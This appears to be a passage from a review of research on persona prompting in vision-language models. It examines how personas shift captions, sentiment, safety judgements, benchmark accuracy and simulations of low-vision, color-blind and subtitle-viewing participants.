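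A stricter comparison used only pairs of personas that differed in a single attribute. Income again had the largest effect and gender the smallest, for every output in both models. The gender pairs are also a very rough substitute for the missing wording baseline, because replacing "Male" with "Female" is about as small as a prompt change can be. In Qwen3-VL, changing the income level changed justifications nine times as much as changing the gender did (0.098 against 0.011), and captions three times as much (0.023 against 0.007). In Gemma4, the ratios were about four for justifications and three for captions. Income therefore seems to affect captions somewhat more than a change of wording alone would. The substitute is imperfect, since a real paraphrase changes more words and gender may have an effect of its own.

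Some of income's effect on justifications may come from repeated vocabulary. If a low-income persona leads the model to mention money in every justification, the justifications will score as similar even when they describe the photograph differently. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* acknowledges this possibility but leaves the obvious check, masking persona-related words before measuring similarity, to future work.

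The team checked whether sampling randomness could explain the income result. It set the temperature to zero, so that repeated runs gave identical text, and changed only the income level of one persona, a conservative, analytical woman. The average similarity between the two income levels was 0.960 for captions and 0.612 for justifications in Qwen3-VL, and 0.823 and 0.554 in Gemma4. In Qwen3-VL, 24 of the 50 captions were identical at both income levels, but the justification changed for every photograph in both models.

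At least for the one persona tested, this rules out random sampling as the source of the gap, but it doesn't rule out sensitivity to wording. A control comparing two paraphrases of "Low income" would have shown how much of the change in the justifications was due to income rather than the wording.

### Why tiny p-values accompany small effects

Da Silva and colleagues analyzed sentiment labels only for Qwen3-VL. The effects on these labels look far more impressive in the statistical tests than in the averages. The scores below run from −2 (Negative) to +2 (Positive).

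| Attribute | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Low −0.32, high −0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| Personality | Pragmatic −0.25, analytical −0.21, empathetic −0.08 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Politics | Conservative −0.23, progressive −0.13 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gender | −0.18 for both | 0.67 |

The 24 personas together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranked scores. The effect size was 0.071 for income and 0.025 for politics, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation).

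A p-value depends on the size of a difference and on how precisely the data measure it. The standard error of a difference between two averages is roughly

s × √(2/n)

where s is the spread of the scores and n is the number in each group. The spread here is about 1.8, since most labels are at one end of the scale or the other. With 30,000 labels in each group, the standard error is about 0.015, so a difference of 0.03 on a scale four points wide already passes the usual test of significance. With 50 labels in each group it would be 0.36, and even the income difference of 0.28 would not pass.

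The calculation also wrongly treats the 30,000 labels as independent. For at least half of the 1,200 combinations of persona and photograph, 98% or more of the 50 runs gave the same label, so the repeated runs add little information. If each combination counts once, each income group has 600 labels and the standard error rises to about 0.10. The income difference is then nearly three standard errors, but the political difference of 0.10 is only one. The May analysis of the texts handles this better by computing one difference per photograph and testing those 50 differences.

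The income result can still matter despite its small effect size. A shift of 0.28 points is equivalent to 7% of the labels flipping all the way from Negative to Positive. Persona was also bound to account for only a small share of the variation, because pleasant and damaged scenes tend to receive opposite labels under any persona.

### Gender matters when the question is about safety

Persona gender had no effect on sentiment, but it can affect other judgements. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) asked four models whether 1,530 street photographs from 56 cities looked safe. All four models produced more "Unsafe" labels with the female persona than with the male one.

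| Model | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.2% | 23.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 12.6% | 8.9% |

The test compared the two personas city by city, using 56 paired differences, so the sheer volume of data does not explain these results. The most likely reason for the contrast with the sentiment study is that the questions differed. Text about women and unsafe streets is common, and a model could easily learn that association, but there is no comparable reason for a woman to find a photograph of a city more negative in general. The models also differed, which may explain part of the contrast.

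The models gave three keywords with each label. When the two personas disagreed about a photograph, the female persona's keywords more often concerned isolation, poor lighting and the absence of pedestrians, while the male persona's more often included "residential" and "well-maintained". Anyone can check "no pedestrians" against the image. The change in judgement therefore came with a change in which visible facts the keywords included, so description and interpretation are less separate than the two outputs in the da Silva studies suggest.

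Beneduce and colleagues call their result persona sensitivity, not demographic fidelity. They had no separate ratings of these photographs from women and men, so they could not compare the personas with real people, as Chen does with people who have a measured condition.

### Agreement with human labels

Under the 24 personas, 77.8% of Qwen3-VL's sentiment labels were at the ends of the scale, either Negative or Positive, compared with 35.3% of the human labels. Without a persona, the model's share was 65% to 66%, so the personas added roughly 12 percentage points to an existing gap of about 30.

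A persona that makes a scene seem slightly worse should move some labels from Neutral to Slightly Negative. A model that rarely uses the middle of the scale can't register this shift, so a persona's influence will show up only when it is strong enough to flip a label.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested whether the personas brought the model's labels closer to those of the five human raters. For each photograph, they compared the most common label from about 1,194 persona runs with the label that at least three raters chose. They did the same with the most common label from only five no-persona runs, once with the model reasoning before it answered and once without. The scores below are macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses in each category and then averages across categories; 1 is perfect.

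| Task | Personas | No persona, reasoning | No persona, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or not | 0.807 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| Positive or not | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.816 |
| Three categories | 0.588 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Five categories | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.425 |

Five runs without a persona did at least as well as more than a thousand runs with one. This is possible because repeating a request gives a better estimate of the model's usual label but does not make that label more accurate.

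The size of the no-persona runs' advantage is uncertain because the comparisons involve at most 50 photographs. The 95% confidence intervals for the persona scores extend about 0.1 in each direction, and the gap of 0.055 on the first task could come from about three photographs. The no-persona runs scored higher in all eight comparisons, but these all draw on the same small set of images.

Two features of the design may also favor the no-persona runs. Pooling all 24 personas into one label hides any single persona that agrees with people better than the rest. The no-persona prompt also gave the model a role, that of an "impartial image annotator" who should evaluate each image objectively. This may encourage moderate labels, just as "Do not apologize for your views" in the persona prompt may encourage extreme ones. Given these limits, one can conclude only that these personas did not improve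 agreement with the raters, and possibly reduced it.

### How much of the gap the instructions created

The prompt in both da Silva studies asked for an objective caption "written independently of your persona" and a justification "in YOUR voice". In the sample answer, which reinforced this difference, the caption describes rubble and broken glass on a pavement, and the justification is a complaint about "the same mess they always leave after those marches downtown".

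A model that followed these instructions perfectly would keep its captions the same across personas and vary only its justifications, even if a persona could transform its descriptions without them. The low DSI for captions therefore partly measures how well the models followed the instructions. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* acknowledges that the task design may account for some of the gap. The remaining small differences in captions are arguably the more interesting result, since the persona affected the captions despite the instruction that it should not.

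The tags partly avoid the problem, because the prompt did not say whether the persona should influence them. Their DSI values, 11.7% and 25.1%, were closer to those of the justifications than to those of the captions. But the tags include both visible things, such as debris, and impressions, such as a feeling of home, and the published index does not separate the two.

Other studies have let a persona shape the caption freely. Jia and colleagues, whose personality prompts barely changed how accurately Qwen2.5-VL-7B named objects in its captions, also scored the wording. On the DOCCI photo collection, BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with one written by a person, was 22.7 without a personality and between 18.1 and 33.0 with one. The score for relations between objects changed by only a few points. So a personality changed the model's wording far more than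 its accuracy in naming objects, even though the model wasn't told to keep the two separate. But two captions can get the same object score while naming different objects, so the content may have varied more than the score did.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Lens of Character*, found something similar in role-play, where the whole answer is supposed to be in character. They combined 50 image-question pairs with six roles and plotted the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B. The states grouped mainly by image and question, and only weakly by role. In one example, the unmodified model had to comment as an aerospace engineer on a photograph of a child eating, and mostly described a pleasant snack. Tang and colleagues consider this a defect and propose a method to correct it. However, their plot doesn't measure how much the written descriptions differed.

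The best evidence that a role can change a description comes from *Role-SynthCLIP* (Huangfu, Wang and Wang, 2025), which used roles to make captions more varied. The researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to adhere strictly to one of five roles, including an observer of details, an analyst of composition and an "Emotional Responder". They then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the captions. The trained model picked the right caption for a COCO photograph 68.6% of the time, compared with 64.3% when trained on captions from a set of generic prompts. The roles evidently made the captions more useful for training than rephrasing a generic prompt did.

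Huangfu and colleagues did not measure how similar the captions were, and they filtered out the ones that fitted the image or the role worst. Their roles also cover different content, such as layout, mood or an implied story. As in Farzulla's first experiment, the question changes along with the role, so the result does not show how "low income" or "conservative" would affect a caption. Repeating the 24-persona experiment without the words "written independently of your persona" would show how far the 2.3% and 3.7% rise.

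## How personas affect accuracy on questions with known answers

Measuring a persona's effect on accuracy requires questions with an answer key, such as what species a bird is or which option in a multiple-choice test is correct. Similarity scores and agreement with a few raters cannot measure this effect.

### Bird experts, car mechanics and two-year-olds

In an early test of this kind, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*) asked a language model to describe each of 200 bird species in 45 words as if it were an ornithologist, and again as if it were a car mechanic. They removed the species' name from each description and gave the rest to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each photograph, CLIP picked the species whose description had the highest cosine similarity to the image. They did the same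 with 196 types of car.

CLIP chose the right answer about twice as often when ChatGPT wrote the descriptions in the persona of the matching expert than when it used the other expert. The persona's age had an even larger effect. CLIP identified about 4% of the cars from descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, compared with 54.9% from those it wrote as a 20-year-old. As a two-year-old, ChatGPT described different cars so similarly that CLIP had little basis for telling them apart.

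The language model wrote its descriptions without seeing the photographs, which CLIP encoded separately. The persona therefore changed the descriptions but had no effect on CLIP's vector for a picture of a cuckoo. A VLM processes the persona and the image in one network, so this experiment can't show how a persona affects the way a VLM processes an image.

The image test also had no description written without a persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) criticizes several studies, including this one, for that gap. So the ornithologist persona may have improved the bird descriptions, or the mechanic persona may have made them worse. The two-year-old persona shows that a persona can make a model leave out information it could otherwise give, which is easier to demonstrate than a persona adding knowledge.

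### A professor, a politician and the answer format

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts on ten VLMs, all now several generations old. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: MMStar, whose 1,500 questions require the image; MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 questions from 30 subjects; and MVBench, which uses video. Three of the prompts give the model a vivid role, as a renowned professor of computer vision, a seasoned politician or a careless student. The baseline prompt only asks for the letter of the correct option.

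All eight open models scored lower on MMStar with the professor persona than with the baseline prompt. Seven dropped by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, dropped by 13.1. Whether the persona helped the two proprietary models depends on which comparison is used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Questions on MMMU-Pro had four options each.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, MMStar | GPT-4o, MMMU-Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMStar | Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro |
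|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: give the letter directly | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Professor | 56.9 | 60.6 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Politician | 54.7 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Careless student | 28.3 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 18.3 |
| No role: put the letter on the last line | 62.3 | 66.2 | 63.1 | 65.8 |

The professor prompt raised GPT-4o's score on MMMU-Pro by 7.1 points over the baseline. But the baseline prompt asks for the letter immediately, whereas the role prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini appear to end with the same request as the bottom row, to put the letter on the last line, which lets the model reason first. Compared with the bottom row, the professor prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by between five and six points and Gemini's by about ten. The models may have reasoned less when given a role, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm that. Scores with the politician prompt, which implies no visual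 expertise, were within three points of those with the professor prompt in every column.

Ismithdeen and colleagues also ran a small test that isolates the effect of a role much better. Four of their other prompts introduce the model as an AI assistant "specializing in analyzing visual content". When they deleted only that introduction, accuracy on MMStar changed by no more than half a point for both GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B. Misspelling, scrambling or capitalizing the baseline instruction moved GPT-4o's score by up to 1.7 points, so the role had less effect than trivial changes of wording. But the role was very general, and "You are a radiologist" might make more difference for an X-ray.

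### Obeying an instruction to make mistakes

Only the careless student role has a dramatic effect on accuracy. Its prompt describes someone who overlooks visual details, rushes and makes frequent mistakes. With this role, the two proprietary models lost about half of their baseline accuracy on average. The accuracy of most open models barely changed. For example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 43.1% on MMMU-Pro with and without the role. InternVL2.5-38B, the largest open model, lost about four points on each of the two image benchmarks.

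Gemini's 18.3% on MMMU-Pro is worse than the 25% that random guessing would earn, and carelessness alone should not do that. Gemini may have chosen wrong options on purpose, which requires some idea of the right one. Or many of its answers may have contained no readable letter, since the scoring counts those as wrong. If Gemini guessed at random whenever its answer was readable, the unreadable share u would follow from

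0.25 × (1 − u) = 0.183, so u ≈ 0.27

Unreadable answers to about a quarter of the questions would be enough to explain the low score. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their extraction of answer letters by hand for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B, but not for Gemini. InternVL2.5-1B got only 19.4% on the same questions when answering as the politician, although that prompt doesn't tell the model to make mistakes. This supports the suspicion that part of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from unreadable answers rather than wrong ones.

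Whether the drop counts as unreliability depends on who is relying on the model. Ismithdeen and colleagues write that an ideal model should "struggle with negative prompts". By that standard, GPT-4o and Gemini followed their instructions well, and the open models, whose scores stayed steady, did not. The standard suits a teacher who wants plausible wrong answers for an exercise, but not someone who reads the answer without having seen the prompt and can't tell whether the model chose it carefully.

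Developers rarely ask a VLM to make errors. Real products are more likely to use a role that only implies errors, such as a toddler or a distracted teenager, and it's less clear how a VLM responds to such a role. Chen found that describing blurred vision left recognition unchanged in all 14 models tested. The careless-student prompt may have had a different effect because it mentions frequent mistakes explicitly, while a description of blur gives only a reason for making them. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

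### Personality prompts that improve captions and lower test scores

The personality prompts that Jia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B fall somewhere in between. Each describes how a person with a certain trait typically behaves, feels and talks. Low conscientiousness implies sloppiness, but high extraversion has no obvious connection to mistakes. The prompts for both traits lowered the model's score on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, many of which are misleading or altered. The benchmark's stricter score gives credit only when the model answers all the questions in a related group correctly.

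| Test | No personality | High extraversion | Low extraversion | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, single questions | 65.6 | 35.4 | 42.2 | 30.1 |
| HallusionBench, related questions together | 40.6 | 14.1 | 23.9 | 13.0 |
| MMStar | 61.1 | 51.1 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| MMBench, English | 81.6 | 75.9 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 80.1 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| MMMU, validation set | 21.3 | 16.0 | 35.8 | 31.3 |
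| Captions, BLEU-4 (DOCCI) | 22.7 | 33.0 | 26.7 | 18.1 |
| Captions, objects (DOCCI) | 65.1 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.4 |

The fall from 40.6 to 14.1 mostly follows from the fall on single questions, though it looks steeper. If the model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its answers to the two questions in a pair are independent, it gets both right with probability p². That gives 0.656² ≈ 0.43 without a personality and 0.354² ≈ 0.13 with high extraversion, close to the published scores.

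Most personalities improved the captions, and high extraversion did so while lowering every other score in the table. This could happen without any change in how the model reads the image. The object score rises when a caption names things that also appear in a person's description, and a model with a talkative persona names more things. BLEU-4 also penalizes captions that are too short. An enthusiastic style earns no credit on a yes-or-no question about a doctored chart. Jia and colleagues similarly explain that an expressive style suits description but clashes with a test that rewards caution.

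Low conscientiousness is the exception, as it lowered all four DOCCI caption scores and the HallusionBench scores. One might expect this from a model acting careless, but carelessness does not explain why its MMStar score was slightly above the baseline.

Unreadable answers might. A coin flip would get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and under low conscientiousness the model got 30.1%. Suppose that it was as accurate as before whenever it gave a clear "yes" or "no". The unclear share u would then be

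0.656 × (1 − u) = 0.301, so u ≈ 0.54

Vague or rambling replies to just over half of the questions could produce the whole drop, even if the model recognizes images as well as before. The low score suggests this explanation but does not prove it, because a model can also score below half by consistently answering incorrectly on misleading images. Jia and colleagues do not describe how they extracted answers from the replies.

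The MMMU scores raise the same suspicion. This exam-style test is mostly multiple choice, and 21.3% is about what a model would get by guessing. Yet the same model got 61.1% on MMStar, and Ismithdeen and colleagues measured 45.8% for its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, on MMMU-Pro, which leaves out questions that a model can answer without the image. It's hard to see how a reserved personality could improve the model's vision enough to raise its score from 21.3% to 35.8%. But it could easily make the replies shorter, and the scoring software is more likely to find an answer letter in a short reply.

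MMBench has the same questions and images in English and Chinese. A high-extraversion persona lowered the model's score by 5.7 points in English and 22.9 in Chinese. Most of the drop in Chinese must come from how the model handled the language or wrote its answer.

All ten personality prompts lowered the stricter HallusionBench score, including prompts for opposite traits. This suggests that adding a long description of a person may cause part of the drop, whatever traits it describes. The study did not test this with an equally long text about something else.

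A personality can also affect answers after the user has replaced it. Jia and colleagues gave the model low extraversion for one round of conversation, then switched it to high. It scored 29.9 on related HallusionBench questions, compared with 14.1 when it had high extraversion from the start and 40.6 when it had no personality. The earlier personality may have weakened the effect of the new one, or the extra round of conversation may itself have affected the score.

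### When the image overwhelms the role

Tang and colleagues see the reverse problem, in which the image affects the answer too much and the role too little. They call this "modality-role interference" and argue that a botanist and a lumberjack should notice different things in the same forest, but a VLM supplies much the same evidence to both. They measure it mainly with the plot of internal states described earlier.

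Their remedy, Character-Aware Visual Intervention (CAVI), alters the model's processing while it answers and needs no retraining. It works in four steps:

- It averages the word vectors of the role's description into one "anchor" vector and keeps only the quarter of the visual tokens closest to it.
- Within the remaining tokens, it weakens whatever does not align with the anchor or with the model's current internal state.
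- As the model writes, it pushes the internal state in the direction in which role prompts usually differ from neutral ones. The strength of the push is 0.15 × max(0, 1 − a/0.4), where a is the share of the model's attention on the image. The push therefore disappears when that share reaches 40%.
- It feeds the filtered visual tokens back into the model's later layers, so that the image still influences the answer.

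Tang and colleagues calculate that the second step improves the ratio of role-relevant signal to noise more than a thousandfold. Their derivation assumes that the step removes almost all of the misaligned part. But with their published setting, the formula multiplies that part by 0.8, which improves the ratio by a factor of at most 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6.

MMRole is a role-playing benchmark in which a judge model rates each answer and a reference answer, and the score is the ratio of the two ratings. On 216 test samples, CAVI raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 1.097 to 1.173 and its correctness score from 1.078 to 1.149. VCD, an existing method for reducing hallucinations that ignores the role, raised the same scores to 1.148 and 1.135, achieving two thirds of CAVI's overall gain and four fifths of its gain in correctness. Much of CAVI's gain may therefore come from correcting the model's general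 neglect of the image rather than from resolving conflicts between the image and the role.

These scores cannot show whether roles reduce accuracy, because the judge has no answer key and the experiment has no condition without a role. CAVI's answer about the child with a snack compares the scene to an "edible experiment" and a NASA thermal image. That suits the aerospace engineer better but tells the reader little more about the photograph. Discarding three quarters of the visual tokens is also risky when the user asks about something outside the character's interests. Tang and colleagues warn that filtering too aggressively discards visual facts and risks hallucinations.

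### Expert roles in medicine and in newer models

The strongest evidence for expert roles comes from medicine. *MAM* (2025), which presents a diagnostic system made of several role-playing models, compared a direct prompt with one that casts the model as a physician. The physician prompt gave more accurate diagnoses on datasets that included medical images, even for brain tumors, where accuracy was already high. This contradicts the results for the computer vision professor persona. A hint about the field may help more with medical images. The physician prompt may also contain useful instructions besides the job title, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the role.

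Studies of newer models often include a role in the prompt without testing its effect separately. *Performance of large language models in the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and two other models on images of colon growths. It ran every case ten times and compared a long, structured prompt with a short one containing a brief role. The prompts also differ in length and structure, so a difference in accuracy would not show what the role contributed. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about medical scans, the standard prompt for two-dimensional images tells every model that it is "an expert medical imaging assistant". The benchmark can still rank the models, but its scores don't show how they would perform without that sentence.

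Text-only experiments have better controls. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers, with and without an expert role. The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. When Gemma-2-27B was prompted to act as a very narrow specialist, its accuracy fell in 22% of the tasks and rose in half as many.

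Irrelevant persona details sometimes affected accuracy more than expertise did. Giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Each model's score was its worst result among a group of such personas, so chance alone would produce some drop, but it is unlikely to explain one this large. A developer who adds a friendly name and backstory to an expert role may lose more accuracy than the expertise adds.

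*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting text models on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles. Overall quality differed little, although the roles did best on advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. They made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct. If expert roles affect answers about images in the same way, they will make a wrong reading of a scan sound more authoritative without making it less likely.

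## How persona answers compare with the people described

Some researchers and designers use persona prompts to replace people in user studies. Instead of asking someone with low vision to try out a sign, they show the sign to a VLM and add "You have low vision". A good stand-in fails to read the sign whenever the person would, so testing the method requires the recorded answers of real people rather than an answer key. Describing a picture for a blind user is a different task, in which the model should report what is there as accurately as it can.

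Chen made this comparison in October 2026, in five studies on low vision, color blindness, subtitles, blurred photographs and visual illusions. The main models were Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash (Gemini), Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 (Opus) and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol (Sol). Each study also included four to eleven open models.

### Three kinds of answer

Chen distinguishes three things that a model can produce for the same question:

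- In a *persona answer*, the model sees the original image and answers as the person in the prompt would. For example, it sees a sharp photograph, reads that its visual acuity is 20/165, and names the object. (At 20/165, a person sees from 20 feet what a typical viewer sees from 165 feet.)
- In a *changed-image answer*, the model has no persona, but the image itself is different, such as a photograph with enough blur to match that acuity.
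- In an *estimate*, the model states how a group of people answered, such as the percentage of adults who thought that the left line was longer.

An estimate measures what a model knows about people, such as the facts about eyesight in an ophthalmology textbook. A model can know many of these facts and still give persona answers that fit a viewer with perfect eyesight.

Chen calculates a *relative effect*, which is the change in a model's score divided by the change in people's scores under the same condition. If blur lowers people's accuracy by 50 percentage points and a model's by 25, the relative effect is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the model's score changes as much as people's, and 0 means that it doesn't change at all. Chen also set equivalence margins, which Farzulla's persona experiment lacked. An effect counts as equal to people's only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between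 0.80 and 1.25, and as absent only if the whole interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20.

The persona's answers should also be compared with predictions from a simple rule that uses only the facts in the prompt. For example, if the prompt gives a reader's visual acuity, anyone can work out roughly how large the print must be without using a model. If the persona predicts people's answers no better than the rule does, the comparison gives no evidence that the model is simulating anyone.

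### Readers with low vision

The reading study uses published measurements of 56 people with low vision. For each person, it uses the size of the smallest letter they can identify on an eye chart and the smallest print in which they can read sentences. Both are on the logMAR scale, where larger values mean larger print and a difference of 0.1 is one line on the chart. The two values often differ. For example, someone with macular disease, which damages the center of the retina, may be able to identify single letters but not read sentences of the same size.

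The models had to copy 24 sentences, each assigned a different print size. The images all showed the text at the same legible size, and the prompt gave the intended print size as a number, so only the persona could make a model fail. Gemini, Opus and Sol copied everything correctly without a persona, but with one they stopped at or near the reader's stated letter-chart acuity. Gemini stopped within one chart line of it for 50 of the 56 readers.

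These results are less impressive when compared with the rule that the reading limit equals the letter-chart acuity. The rule is off by 0.15 logMAR on average, or one and a half chart lines. Sol did about as well, and Gemini and Opus did slightly worse.

The persona also stated each reader's contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. A linear regression on these two facts and acuity predicted which people read worse than their acuity suggests, with a correlation of 0.38. No model's correlation exceeded 0.20, and none was distinguishable from zero. However, Chen fitted the regression to the measured limits of the other 55 readers, which the models never saw. The regression shows that the persona contained useful information, but a model might need examples to learn how to weigh it.

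Chen also filtered the images to remove the detail each reader could not see, based on their acuity and contrast sensitivity, and had the models read the filtered sentences without a persona. In five of seven models, the average reading limit was within about one chart line of the human average. But for individual readers, all seven models had errors one to two lines larger than those of the acuity rule. A filter based only on acuity and contrast sensitivity can't reproduce damage to one part of the retina.

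A study of typefaces supports the result for averages. In *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility*, Legge, Xiong and colleagues (2026) filtered text to simulate an acuity of about 20/90 and gave it to 11 text-recognition models. For nine of the models, the smallest readable print changed about as much as it did for people. But those people had normal vision and read the same filtered text, so the experiment does not test whether the filter matches what someone with low vision sees.

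### Forty people and their example answers

An earlier study, *Not There Yet* (Natalie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), built a persona for each of 40 people with low vision. Participants described up to 25 images and answered multiple-choice questions about the objects, colors and numbers of things in them. They got 60.4% of the questions right on average, with individual scores ranging from 0% to 99%. GPT-4o then answered as each participant. The table shows how often its choices agreed with theirs.

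| What the prompt contained | Agreement |
|---|---|
| An assistant with full vision | 0.59 |
| An assistant with an unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| A blind assistant, with no image | 0.35 |
| The participant's vision information, brief or detailed | 0.59 |
| The participant's answers to other images | 0.59 |
| Vision information plus example answers of both kinds | 0.67 to 0.70 |

The repeated 0.59 is roughly what a model would score if it ignored the impairment. When the prompt mentioned only an unspecified impairment, GPT-4o still answered 92% of the questions correctly. The participants were right 60% of the time, so a model that gets nearly everything right will agree with them about that often.

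Detailed vision information changed some answers. The average agreement score stayed the same, but the standard deviation fell from 0.33 to 0.22. GPT-4o's answers probably moved closer to those of some participants and further from those of others.

The blind assistant always answered "I can't tell", so its score of 0.35 means that participants chose this option for about 35% of the questions. They got 60% right, so only around 5% of their answers were wrong. The participants evidently knew when they could not see something, and a good stand-in has to predict when that would happen.

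Example answers may help the model simply by showing which of two fixed strategies suits a participant better: answering like a sighted viewer or always saying "I can't tell". The two strategies' agreement scores add up to 0.94 on average. If the sum is similar for every participant, the published averages and spread imply that using the better strategy for each one would score at least 0.70, which is as good as the best persona. Choosing that strategy requires some knowledge of the participant's answers, but even one example gives a strong hint. Natalie and colleagues didn't test this approach, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.70 is weak evidence that the model simulated anyone's sight.

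GPT-4o's free descriptions also contained more detail than the personas should have allowed. In one answer, it wrote that it could not identify specific details, then described plates, a tiled background, and utensils or hands. When the prompt included example answers, it used more cautious wording and sometimes answered that it could not tell.

Chen also gave the reading personas a worked example, which showed a sentence at two print sizes, one that the reader could read and one that was too small. The models' errors fell, but no more than the errors of a rule that moved the stated acuity into the range between the two sizes.

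### Color blindness

Ishihara plates are patterns of colored dots that hide a number. On one of them, people with normal color vision read 8 and people with red or green blindness read 3. In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) showed 25 plates to six models. All six could explain the test and the conditions it detects.

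With a normal-vision persona, GPT-4o read 90.5% of the numbers correctly. It gave the expected answer 23.6% of the time as a red-blind viewer and 5.9% of the time as a green-blind viewer. Only 17 plates have an expected number for these viewers, so it got four plates right as a red-blind viewer and one as a green-blind viewer, a plate on which everyone sees 12.

The plates do not test for blue blindness, so a model given a blue-blind persona should report the same numbers as a viewer with normal vision. But GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 19 to 15 of the 21 usable plates (71.4%), and to nine when the prompt also included an example. Chance may explain some of the drop, but the persona seems to have changed the answers without making them resemble those of the people it described. Most of the other models gave nearly the same answers for both personas.

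Ishihara plates are famous, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training. Chen used a different test, the Farnsworth D-15, in which the viewer arranges 15 colored caps by hue. The direction of a color-blind viewer's mistakes shows which type of color blindness they have. The reference pattern came from 39 people: 12 red-blind, 23 green-blind and 4 blue-blind. Each model sorted 20 random layouts for each type, so the maximum score was 60.

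| Method | Layouts with the expected type of mistake, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No persona | 0 for Gemini, Opus and Sol |
| Persona | Gemini 37, Opus 44, Sol 13 |
| The green-blind order for every type | 20 |
| The textbook order for the stated type | 60 |
| Changed colors, no persona | 54 to 59 |

The personas clearly affected Gemini and Opus, but mostly by eliciting a stereotype of color blindness. Both models were right on all 20 green-blind layouts, and on the blue-blind ones Gemini got 15 right and Opus got 17. On the red-blind layouts, Gemini got 2 right and Opus got 7, because both usually gave the green-blind order. Sol mostly sorted the caps like a viewer with normal vision.

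When Chen changed the colors to match what each type of viewer sees, the same models almost always made the kind of mistake those viewers make. The models can therefore produce the pattern when the image's colors reflect the limitation. The published data include only group scores for the 39 people, so the test can't show whether any method predicts an individual's answers.

### Differences between groups and individuals

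User studies often try to find out how people differ, so a model that stands in for participants is of limited use if it gets only the average right. Chen tested whether personas capture such differences, using a study of subtitles that recorded 88 to 94 viewers per task. Some viewers were deaf or hard of hearing, and the others were hearing people who spoke English, Polish or Spanish. Each viewer's persona stated their language, age, gender, level of English and hearing.

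In one task, viewers chose the better of two line breaks for 30 subtitled frames. Some chose the break that keeps a phrase together in 23% of trials, and others chose it every time. When models answered with personas describing these viewers, the spread of choices was 8 to 20 times smaller than the viewers' for Gemini and Sol, and zero for Opus. Adding a persona changed a model's agreement with the viewer it described by no more than 0.002.

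The stated facts do not predict who prefers which break, so no model could have identified the individuals from them. Real choices were more informative. Given ten of a person's answers, the models predicted the other twenty with 72% to 76% accuracy, close to the 74% of a simple predictor using the same ten. The models did equally well when Chen removed the persona and kept the ten answers.

Another task asked whether viewers preferred subtitles on two lines or three. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers, a difference of 48 percentage points. Every persona chose two lines, and so did the models when given no persona. A designer who tried only a deaf persona would have seen its answer match the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers' and might have credited the persona, even though the models chose two lines by default.

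Chen considered 33 comparisons between groups of viewers and dropped those in which a model did not detect the change to the subtitles even without a persona. That left 22 for each model, and the human groups clearly differed in 7 of them. The groups had only 9 to 27 viewers, so the size of each difference is uncertain, but no persona reproduced any of the seven.

A larger study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), asked 673 US adults to rate how arousing, dramatic and novel they found short Instagram videos. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni watched the same videos and predicted each person's ratings from a profile. Women gave higher ratings than men, but the models predicted a smaller difference. The models also predicted higher ratings for younger viewers, although the people's ratings did not differ clearly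 by age.

Agreement with the matching person was 0.14 for both models, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. The human reference was only 0.29, because people react to videos very differently. When Shrestha and colleagues shuffled the profiles, agreement fell to 0.02 for Gemini and 0.12 for Qwen. Gemini therefore used the profiles, but a wrong profile may be worse than none, so the drop does not measure how much the right one adds.

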